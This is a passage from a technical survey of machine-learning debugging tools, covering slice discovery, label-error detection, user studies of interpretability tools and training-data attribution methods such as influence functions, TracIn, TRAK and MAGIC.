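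On a collection of faces, the spotlights for a model that predicts gender highlighted side views, young children, shadowed faces, Black people in poor light and Asian people. The program had no information about age or race. The results for chest X-rays were less clear. Images in one group had the letter "R" at the edge, and those in another had very high contrast, but both groups were also easy to spot in a list sorted by loss. Because the researchers weren't radiologists, they couldn't interpret other groups.

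A further test of the Spotlight used 600 trials, each with a planted fault. Each trial used 3,000 images in 60 small groups, such as Chihuahuas, and gave random labels to all 50 images in one group. The Spotlight usually scored about 0.7 on F1, which combines the share of that group's images it found with the share of its selection that came from the group. Two clustering methods did worse or less consistently. However, the trials changed the labels but not the network, so many of the "errors" were correct predictions that no longer matched the label.

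### Slices with names

A person still has to work out what the examples in a spotlight have in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds a step that describes the common feature in words. It uses embeddings from models such as CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions. These models give a picture of a racing car and the words "racing car" similar embeddings, so a program can compare pictures with phrases directly.

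Domino divides the examples into groups with a mixture model. This assumes that every example belongs to one of several groups, and that each group has its own cloud of embeddings z, its own mix of labels y and its own mix of predictions ŷ. The program adjusts the groups to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) P(zᵢ | j) P(yᵢ | j)^γ P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where j runs over the groups. The exponent γ controls a trade-off. If it is small, the groups consist mainly of images that look alike. If it is large, the groups are more uniform in their type of error, such as cars that the model failed to recognise.

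To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average for the most common class in the group. For a group of cars, this leaves whatever sets them apart from other cars. Domino then searches thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* reports that Domino found a standard ImageNet network for recognising cars did badly on photographs taken from inside a car and on photographs of racing cars.

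Nobody knows all the slices on which a real model fails, so Eyuboglu and colleagues planted some. They built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a model that did badly on a known slice. They created the weakness in three ways:

| Planted cause | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Rarity | Reduced a subgroup to between 1% and 10% of its class |
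| Spurious correlation | Made the label correlate with something else in the data |
| Wrong labels | Changed between 1% and 30% of a subgroup's labels |

Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked thousands of phrases as possible names for a slice. The correct name or a synonym came first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause, and was among the top ten in about half.

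Simpler methods sometimes matched or beat Domino. For slices with a spurious correlation, dividing the examples into the cells of a confusion matrix worked better than Domino's mixture model. The tested model's own embeddings were about 15 percentage points worse than CLIP's overall, but the gap was much smaller for these slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a model that relies on the correlated feature probably encodes it in its embeddings.

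d'Eon and colleagues dispute Domino's comparison with the Spotlight. The reported scores didn't match their own experience, and they suspect that the program's settings were wrong for their method. They do expect the Spotlight to have trouble with spurious correlations. If a model recognises water birds by the water behind them, a duck on grass will have an embedding close to those of land birds. Most of its neighbours are land birds with correct predictions, so the average loss in that region stays low. Domino also takes the labels into account, which could help it separate the duck from its neighbours.

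For text, Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, group a language model's errors and then check which of 38 linguistic features are unusually common in each group. In a grammar-judging task, one group contained sentences with misused prepositions, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on", which the model had accepted as grammatical. Their method, Edisa, also replaces the label with the difference between the label and the model's probabilities, so it can treat a near miss differently from a confident mistake.

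### Where the suspicion is misplaced

An unusual example with a correct label can look just like a mislabelled one. In the test-set study, the examples flagged as possible errors included a photograph of an aeroplane taken from the pilot's seat and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine, both correctly labelled. Some of the workers' corrections were mistaken even when all five workers agreed on them. In the Amazon reviews, confident learning had trouble with sarcasm. It suggested that a one-star review reading "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b" should have had five stars.

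*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a similar mismatch on CIFAR-10, where the errors selected by confident learning did not match those that people recognised. This is a good reason not to delete suspected errors automatically, since some will be rare examples needed for training. The WinoGrande results support this, as the third of examples with the lowest confidence was more useful than a random third on both tests.

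A slice shows where a model fails but not why. Domino can produce the same kind of group whether the examples are rare, have wrong labels, or lack a feature that the model relies on, and each cause needs a different remedy. For example, some models for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays do badly on patients without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Correcting labels wouldn't fix this. The developers would need more X-rays of untreated patients, or a training method that stops the model from using the drain, and they would have to retrain the model to find out whether the change worked.

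All these methods also depend on some difference between the model's predictions and the recorded labels. If a mistake is consistent, the model learns to repeat it. For example, if labellers call nearly every picture of a toad a frog, the model will give "frog" a high probability for toads. The loss on these pictures will be low, and they will appear in the easy region of a data map. Cross-validation doesn't help, because all four parts of the data have the same mistake. The guarantee for confident learning doesn't cover such cases, because it requires, for example, that toads get the label "toad" more often than animals of any other class do.

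Errors in the census labels would also go undetected if the labels record a couple's joint income, because a model can predict those errors from household role. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino can create a false sense of security, and they advise developers to also test their models on accurately labelled, representative data. For the census records, that would mean collecting each person's earnings separately.

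## Experiments on whether people find real faults, 2020 to 2026

Every tool described so far gives a person something to examine, whether a chart, an edited record or a shortlist of suspicious images. To test whether that person finds a real fault, researchers need to know of a fault or plant one, and not tell users what it is. If users know what to look for, the test only measures whether they can confirm it. A second group has to attempt the same task with a simpler method, such as checking a random sample of the model's mistakes, because good users may find the fault with any tool. The experiment with invented shopping and sleep data had known patterns and uninformed users, but it had no such comparison group because everyone used the same kind of charts.

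### What 52 papers offered as proof

The evidence for most tools is weaker. For *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), Subramonyam and Hullman collected 414 papers on visualisation for machine learning, found 76 that met their criteria, and closely read 52 of those. To qualify, a paper had to present an interactive tool, explain how users could improve a model or its data, and include some evaluation. The sample includes the What-If Tool and Blocks.

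| What the paper reports | Papers, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| A case study of somebody using the tool | 52 |
| An action taken or proposed because of a finding | 42 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| An action that somebody actually took | 27 |
| The effect of an action on the model or its training | 19 |
| An action that an expert took | 15 |
| A measurement of how well users performed | 8 |

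All 52 papers promise some improvement, but 33 give no concrete evidence of one. The usual evidence is one to three stories in which somebody uses the tool and learns something. Subramonyam and Hullman compare such a story to an existence proof, because it shows that the tool can help at least once. To show that the tool helps on average, researchers would have to study more cases and compare them with what experts do without it.

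The papers also rarely report how hard it was to find a good example. A team that tried its tool on twenty models and made one discovery could publish the same case study as a team that succeeded on its first attempt. Many teams used famous datasets such as ImageNet, where they already knew some of the patterns, so they may have adjusted the tool until those patterns appeared. Some had the same few experts help design the tool and then judge it.

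The counts are slightly uncertain because the two researchers divided the papers between them, so for most papers only one person decided what counted as an action or an effect.

### Faults planted in the census records

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues ran a stricter test with the census records. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built those problems into the data. Eleven data scientists each received a notebook containing the records, a trained model, a tool for interpreting it and some questions. Six of the eleven had a readable model with one curve per feature, like the one Caruana's team had used for pneumonia. The other five used SHAP to interpret a model made of many decision trees.

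| Problem | How it appeared in the study | Identified by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate names | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate employer types | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded both in words and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges | Weekly hours grouped into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
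| Changes over time | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A request for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The high scores in the last two rows are unsurprising because the questions nearly revealed the problem. In the other four cases, the question named the relevant feature (such as "age") but not the fault, and participants identified the problem in 11 of 44 attempts.

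Seven of the eleven didn't identify the false ages, which should have been hard to miss. In the full dataset, 10% of high earners is about 1,170 people, and the change made the model's predictions jump at exactly age 38.

A plain list of the employer types might have been more useful than either tool for finding the duplicate names, since it would include all three versions. No participants worked with only such lists, so the results show how much data scientists missed while using the tools, but not whether they would have missed more without them. Participants did better with one tool than with the other, but the two groups also had different models, which may explain part of the difference.

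Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey of 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, few people could accurately describe what the charts showed, despite standard tutorials. Some trusted a tool because it was publicly available and produced charts. They leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to deploy it in these cases.

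A team could be worse off with a tool than without one if its members look at a chart that none of them understands and conclude that they have checked the model.

### Dogs, backgrounds and wrong labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising animals. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, which colour each part of an image by its estimated importance to the prediction. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

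The study compared three ways of drawing the maps. The median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels. People clearly rejected the second model, but most said they did so because its predictions were wrong, not because of the maps.

In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model to tell birds from dogs after flipping 10% of the training labels. They compared its maps for the mislabelled images with maps for the same images from a model trained on the correct labels. The pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 on a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical. The map of a mislabelled image therefore looked roughly as it would have if the label had been right, so it could hardly have helped anyone find the error.

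The maps were better at exposing a spurious correlation. When the researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, the maps highlighted the background. For a dog-breed model with the same kind of fault, most testers said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some people who had noticed the problem still recommended the model.

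All the testers had maps, so the study can't show how they would have done with predictions alone. Dog breeds also make wrong predictions easy to spot. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the predictions in a field they know nothing about.

### When nobody mentions the fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made the missing comparison in their next study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and warned one group but not the other about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation.

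SmoothGrad draws an attribution map by averaging the results for slightly noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images. The remaining method ranks the training images by their estimated influence on a prediction.

The faulty models had learned to associate one class with an artificial signal: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers confirmed this by adding the signal to other images. They called a model faulty if this switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and sound if it did so less than 10% of the time. The median ratings for the dog-breed models were:

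| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV was the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they were given a warning.

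The ratings in the table are slightly more favourable to the tools than that conclusion. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated both models 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the faulty model 3. These explanations made people hesitate, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hesitant tester may well approve a faulty model. People who saw the ranking of training images rated the two models the same.

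TCAV's success also depended on the user knowing what to test. Somebody has to collect pictures of stripes before TCAV can measure their effect, and few people would do this unless they already suspected that stripes affected the model. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. If the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, the engineer has to think of the tag before testing for its effect.

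Attribution maps don't require the user to name a suspected fault in advance, but they can raise false alarms. The researchers compared maps of tagged dog photographs with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For the simplest method, the similarity was 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. The other three methods scored higher for the models that relied on the tag, but by no more than 0.07. A bright patch over the tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. The maps can also miss a real fault. They scarcely matched background blur even when the model relied on it, with scores from 0.13 to 0.35.

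Editing an image gives a clearer answer. The researchers decided which models were faulty by adding the signal to an image and running the model again. But an engineer who has never thought about the tag won't try that either.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations after all, and proposes a score for comparing any type of explanation on this task. Even with a high score, people would still have to notice the difference and act on it, and the dog-breed testers often failed to act on what they noticed.

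### Putting a failing group into words

Slice discovery algorithms could help when people don't already suspect a particular fault, since they search for groups of failures without being told what to look for. A person then has to describe what the images in a group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these descriptions are true.

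The researchers used a model that detects objects in everyday photographs and did not plant any errors. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced 20 slices each, covering aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they made 20 groups of randomly chosen images in which the model had missed the object. Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each described 12 groups, looking at 20 images from each. The students didn't know which method had produced a group.

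Because the faults were natural, there was no answer key. The researchers instead checked each description against a new sample of images:

gap = accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on images that fit the description

A description counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. For example, if the model detects 70% of all trains but only 45% of trains at night, the gap is 25 points, so "trains at night" would be correct.

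They used CLIP to rank the photographs by how well each fit a description, then checked the best matches by eye. They found enough images for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Average number of images that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino did about twice as well as random errors, the clearest advantage over a plain method in any of these experiments. The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could be due to chance. Domino's lead may be somewhat overstated, because it typically uses CLIP embeddings to form its groups and the researchers used CLIP to find the images for checking. The results are also uncertain because the researchers couldn't check 44 descriptions, some of which may have described rare groups that were real weaknesses.

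Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. Of the Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for those two methods. This casts doubt on the common practice of judging such algorithms by whether their groups look coherent.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors, so they can select only the failures from a group on which the model does no worse than usual. Suppose a model misses 30% of all giraffes, and also 30% of giraffes behind fences. An algorithm could still collect 20 missed giraffes behind fences. A person looking at those images would probably describe the group correctly but wrongly conclude that fences cause the errors.

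People also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three students described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 12 slices, all three descriptions were different.

Replacing the students with software would not have solved this at the time. Johnson and colleagues cite 2022 research in which models that automatically described slices often produced nonsense. Even a fluent description can be as wrong as a student's if it is based on the same unrepresentative images.

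Several students asked to see more than the 20 images, and one wanted to search for others to test a description. Allowing this would be a fairly easy improvement. A company that wrongly blames fences could spend months collecting photographs of fenced giraffes, when looking at a few dozen first would have exposed the mistake.

### Finding errors in video

Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023) compared interactive charts with a plain search tool more directly in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples where and how*. Their program, Sprite, helps people train models on frames from videos. Twenty employees of a large technology company looked for mistakes made by two models, one that classified construction workers by their size in the picture and one that detected them.

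Ten participants could search the frames only with a query language. The other ten could also use a timeline of the models' scores and a scatterplot comparing two models. If one model found a worker in a frame and the other classified the scene as empty, at least one of them had to be wrong, and the frame would stand out in the scatterplot. Each task lasted 20 minutes.

Song and colleagues sorted the mistakes into 11 types, such as those in dark scenes or blurred frames. They report averages per type, which correspond to these averages per person:

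| Average per person | Search only | Search and charts |
|---|---|---|
| Images found, size task | 7 | 22 |
| Types of mistake found, size task | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Images found, detection task | 16 | 36 |
| Types of mistake found, detection task | 4.7 | 7.0 |

Counting images probably overstates the charts' benefit. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so somebody who finds one mistake on the timeline can quickly collect a dozen copies of it. Counting types of mistake is fairer, and by that measure people found about 50% more with the charts.

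Even that figure is tentative, because the researchers didn't test whether the differences in mistakes found could be due to chance. One researcher also helped participants write queries and knew which group each person was in. The types of mistake came from participants' guesses about why the model had failed. Nobody retrained a model to find out whether the collected images improved it.

People who had the charts also rated the system as easier to use and less mentally demanding. However, ModelTracker's users had also preferred their tool, and they did not build better models with it.

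### What the experiments leave out

Tool builders can reasonably reply to the discouraging results that people using the What-If Tool found two real bugs that ordinary testing had missed. A laboratory session of an hour or so can't reproduce the conditions of that work, because participants who first saw the dataset that morning don't know which features ought to matter.

Subramonyam and Hullman found that 14 of their 52 papers explicitly called for this kind of familiarity with the data. They also defend case studies, in which researchers work on a real problem with experts and report what they learned, as a way of exploring a design. But they object to papers that go on to claim that such tools improve machine learning in general. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) similarly warns that current experiments might not transfer to real-world use.

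Unfamiliarity with the data explains some of the failures better than others. A data scientist who had filled in the missing ages with the average would probably have recognised the jump at 38. But people can see that "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" mean the same thing without knowing the census data. Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain why people approved a model after noticing something wrong with it.

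The case studies and the experiments both suggest that these tools work best for people who already have a definite expectation to compare with the model's behaviour. The researcher who used the What-If Tool to find a missing feature had expected that feature to matter. In the dog-breed study, the only people who rejected the faulty model had received a warning and a tool for testing specific concepts. There is less evidence that the tools help people discover a fault they had no reason to suspect.

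Domino's result is the best evidence that these tools can sometimes help people find real faults, and Blocks also exposed duplicate classes in ImageNet. But even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions that the researchers could check were wrong, so a team should test its conclusion on new examples before it pays for more data or delays a release.

How much these tools help in ordinary work is still unknown. Case studies leave out teams that tried a tool and found nothing, and the experiments used data that wasn't the participants' own. A better trial would plant faults in teams' own modelling projects, give only some teams the tool, and count how many faults each team found and how long it took.

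## Tracing a prediction to training examples, 2017 to 2026

Retraining a model without certain examples, as Pradhan and colleagues did with groups of census records, usually takes too much computation. Since 2017, researchers have developed methods for estimating the result without retraining.

### The effect of leaving out one example

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in a model's output when the model is trained without that example. If a model gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a frog, and retraining it the same way without one image lowers this to 70%, that image's effect is 20 percentage points. Most methods use the loss on one test item as the output.

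CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so measuring each image's effect directly, by retraining without it, would take 50,000 more training runs. Chance could still distort the results, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are usually random. Two runs on identical data therefore produce slightly different models, and the difference can easily exceed the effect of one image. Researchers either average over many runs or fix the random choices so that only the data differ.

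An example's effect also depends on the rest of the data. If 50 documents state the same fact, leaving out one may change almost nothing, but leaving out all 50 would remove the fact.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique that statisticians had used since the 1970s. They ask how the model would change if one example counted slightly more during training. Calculus gives the answer without retraining:

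I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z | The training example |
| z_test | The test item |
| θ̂ | The trained model's parameters |
| L(z, θ̂) | The loss on z with those parameters |
| ∇L | The gradient: for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases |
| ᵀ | An instruction to multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results |
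| H | The Hessian, a square table of how fast each entry of the average gradient changes as each parameter changes |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of that table |

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient for the training example gives the direction in which extra weight on that example would move the parameters. The inverse Hessian accounts for all the other examples and enlarges the movement in directions where the average loss is nearly flat. The gradient for the test item then converts the movement into a change in the test loss. Removing one of n examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so the estimated effect is −I/n.

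The mean of five numbers is a model simple enough to check by hand. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 have a mean of 4. The mean is the value θ that minimises the average loss, where the loss for each number z is ½(z − θ)². For z = 10, the gradient is θ − z = 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1, so extra weight on the 10 moves the mean by −1 × (−6) = 6 per unit of weight. Removing the 10 changes its weight by −1/5, which gives an estimated change of −1.2. The real change is −1.5, because the mean of the other four numbers is 2.5.

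| Number left out | Real change in the mean | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +0.6 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.4 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −1.2 |

The estimates are too small because the formula uses the slope at full weight, and the slope steepens from 1.2 to about 1.9 as the weight of the 10 falls from 1 to 0. With n numbers, the real change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so it is 25% larger than the estimate for five numbers but only 0.1% larger for a thousand.

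The estimate for a test loss can be less accurate. If the test item is a 3, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 when the mean falls from 4 to 2.5. The formula predicts a fall of 1.2, which would give an impossible loss of −0.7. The formula is most accurate when removing the example hardly changes the model.

### Testing the formula on real models

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid writing it out. For each test item, they approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient, then reuse that product for every training example.

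The formula assumes that the average loss has only one lowest point and that training has reached it. This is true of some simple models but not of most neural networks. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images, and their estimates for the 500 most influential images closely matched the results of actual retraining. They also tested a neural network that hadn't finished training. The correlation between estimates and retraining results was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and each retraining run started from the existing parameters.

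In another test, Koh and Liang planted a fault in hospital records used to predict whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data had 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who hadn't, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. Reading the model's weights was little help, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But the four children in the training data each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as any other patient on the prediction for a randomly chosen misclassified child.

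The method also helped find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped a tenth of the labels in a collection of 4,147 emails, then ranked the emails by each one's estimated effect on the model's loss on that same email. Checking the emails in that order corrected the labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

Influential examples don't have to resemble the test item. Some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a photograph of a fish were pictures of dogs.

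### TracIn follows the training run

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, do without the Hessian. Their method, TracIn, follows how the test loss changes each time training uses the example. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, derives it from a single training step. The step moves the parameters θ against the gradient for the current example, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

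θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(z, θₜ)

The test loss then falls by approximately η ∇L(z_test, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₜ). The step therefore lowers the test loss if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a program is estimating a mean and its current estimate is 4. Training on the value 10 with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 4.6. For a test value of 3, the formula predicts that the loss rises by 0.6, but it actually rises by 0.78, from 0.5 to 1.28.

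TracIn adds up these effects over all of training. Its ideal form requires every step to use a single example, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes as unrealistic because training would be far too slow. Saving the parameters after every step would also take too much storage. The practical version adds up the products of gradients at a few saved checkpoints, and loses some accuracy by skipping the steps between them.

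TracIn is simple to program and works on models that haven't finished training. Its main computational demand is calculating a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint. It estimates something slightly different from the leave-one-out effect, because it counts only the immediate effect of each training step that used the example. Leaving the example out would also have changed every later step.

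### Datamodels and TRAK

*Datamodels* (2022) returns to real retraining. The researchers trained many models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recorded each model's output for a target image. They then fitted a formula that gives every training image i a weight wᵢ and predicts the output for any subset S by adding up the weights of the images in it:

prediction(S) = Σ wᵢ, for all i in S

To test the formula, they chose new subsets, trained 100 models on each, and averaged their outputs. The formula's predictions matched these averages almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that a simple sum can describe how training data affect a neural network's output, at least for random halves of a small image collection.

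Datamodels rely on observed results, so they don't need the assumptions behind the influence function. However, estimating the 50,000 weights for each target image requires training a very large number of models, although the same models can be reused for every target image.

*TRAK* (2023) is a method that needs less computation. It treats the network as approximately linear in its parameters, and its results depend on how good that approximation is. It needs only a few trained models, and it shrinks each gradient to a short list of random combinations of its entries, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. With ten models, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, TRAK computes 600,000 gradients. Its developers used it on ImageNet classifiers, the language models BERT and mT5, and CLIP.

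### Models with up to 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the influence function to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The Hessian of a model that size has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they used an approximation called EK-FAC, which handles each layer of the network separately.

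They used it to study how the models generalise. In larger models, the most influential training texts were more abstractly related to the output. Training texts in one language also influenced output in another. But influence fell almost to zero when a training text had the key phrases in the opposite order. For instance, a sentence that names a country and then its capital would contribute little to an answer that names the capital first.

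These patterns are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) has converged. Their most serious objection is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. If they are right, approximating the inverse Hessian more accurately won't be enough to make influence functions reliable.

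### Scoring estimates against retraining

The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers remove a random part of the training data, such as 1%, train a new model on the rest, and record its loss on a test item. They repeat this with many random subsets. The attribution method predicts the loss for each subset, and the LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and real losses. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the real one.

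The LDS compares only the order of the estimates, so their sizes can be wrong without lowering the score. Apart from the zero, the estimates for the five numbers above are all 20% too small, but their order is correct, so their rank correlation with the real changes is 1.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) compares its method with two earlier ones, TRAK and EK-FAC. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a random 1% of the images missing, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the earlier methods about 0.25. The earlier methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

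MAGIC computes the influence function exactly. It works backwards through training from the final model and calculates, for each step, how a small change in an example's weight would have altered the final loss. Unlike TracIn, it includes the effects of that change on all later steps. To avoid saving the model after every step, it recalculates earlier states as needed.

For one test item, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower for a single item, but their compute barely rises with the number of items, so they need less than MAGIC once there are somewhere between 20 and 100 items. For all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, MAGIC would take as much compute as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, which approaches the 50,000 runs needed to retrain the model with each training image left out in turn.

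MAGIC leads partly because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the random choices in training and predicted how one specific model would have turned out with different data. TRAK and EK-FAC estimate the average result of retraining, so they can't predict how a particular run will differ from that average.

MAGIC also works only if results vary smoothly with small changes in the data, which isn't true of many standard training procedures. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't trace the effects of data used in those steps. MAGIC's accuracy also falls as more data are removed. Even an exact influence function would give −1.2 for the five numbers, because the error comes from extending a straight line too far.

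### Tests with known sources

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so many tests use tasks where researchers already know which documents matter. *DATE-LM* (2025) compares methods on choosing training data, filtering toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best on every task, and simple methods that don't estimate influence at all were sometimes good enough. The results also depended on details of each test's setup.

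Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, varied one such detail at a time. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the documents stating a fact were the model's only source for it. For a fact stated in N documents, they measured what share of those documents appeared in the top N of each method's ranking.

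With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents. With 50 per fact, it found less than 10%, while EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, TRAK's share dropped to nearly zero. BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by shared words and gives rare words more weight, did well throughout, but its task was easy because each function had a unique name.

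Some of the decline may not be a mistake by the methods. When 50 documents state a fact, each one's true leave-one-out effect may be tiny. But Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual calculation. If the model gives a word the probability p, its gradient under the standard loss is

∇L_standard = (1 − p) ∇L_log-odds

where the log-odds loss is −ln[p / (1 − p)]. If the model has learned to give the key word a probability of 99%, the standard loss shrinks that word's gradient to a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The word that states the fact then contributes almost nothing to the document's score, while less predictable words dominate it. Using the log-odds loss and averaging only the highest-scoring words raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points for several methods.

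The methods also differ in how they rank the training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Rankings were moderately similar within a family. Similarity between families was low and varied by task, but changed little from one model to another.

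Schoenegger and Roth suggest that different families of methods can still do equally well in practice because they tend to agree on which of two documents matters more, even if their complete rankings differ. That may be enough for choosing data, but someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer could get a different explanation from each family. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because it measures agreement between methods and not the effects of removing documents.

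### Gradient size without a target

A method can also score well for the wrong reason. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests this and introduces a set of tools called BehaviorTrace. The experiment uses reinforcement learning, in which a language model generates its own training examples, called rollouts, and a program rewards the better ones.

Nautiyal trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a short warm-up on ten examples, the model trained for 1,000 steps. During the first 200, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining reduced the rate of this response by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other rollouts made no difference, so the rewarded ones were a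 cause of the behaviour.

The attribution methods then ranked all the rollouts. The table gives the share of the top-ranked rollouts that had received the bonus, in three runs that differed only in their random choices:

| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at "QZXBT" | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

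The targeted methods did much better than chance, but so did ranking training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the habit. This ranking reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs.

This happens because the training procedure compares several responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them if they all receive the same reward. The bonus made the rewards differ, which produced larger gradients. Ranking steps by gradient size therefore picks out those in which the model learned something, regardless of what it learned. Among the early steps where the model learned something, every method was within about three percentage points of chance. The main test also couldn't have separated good rollouts from irrelevant ones within a step, because it stored one gradient for the whole step.

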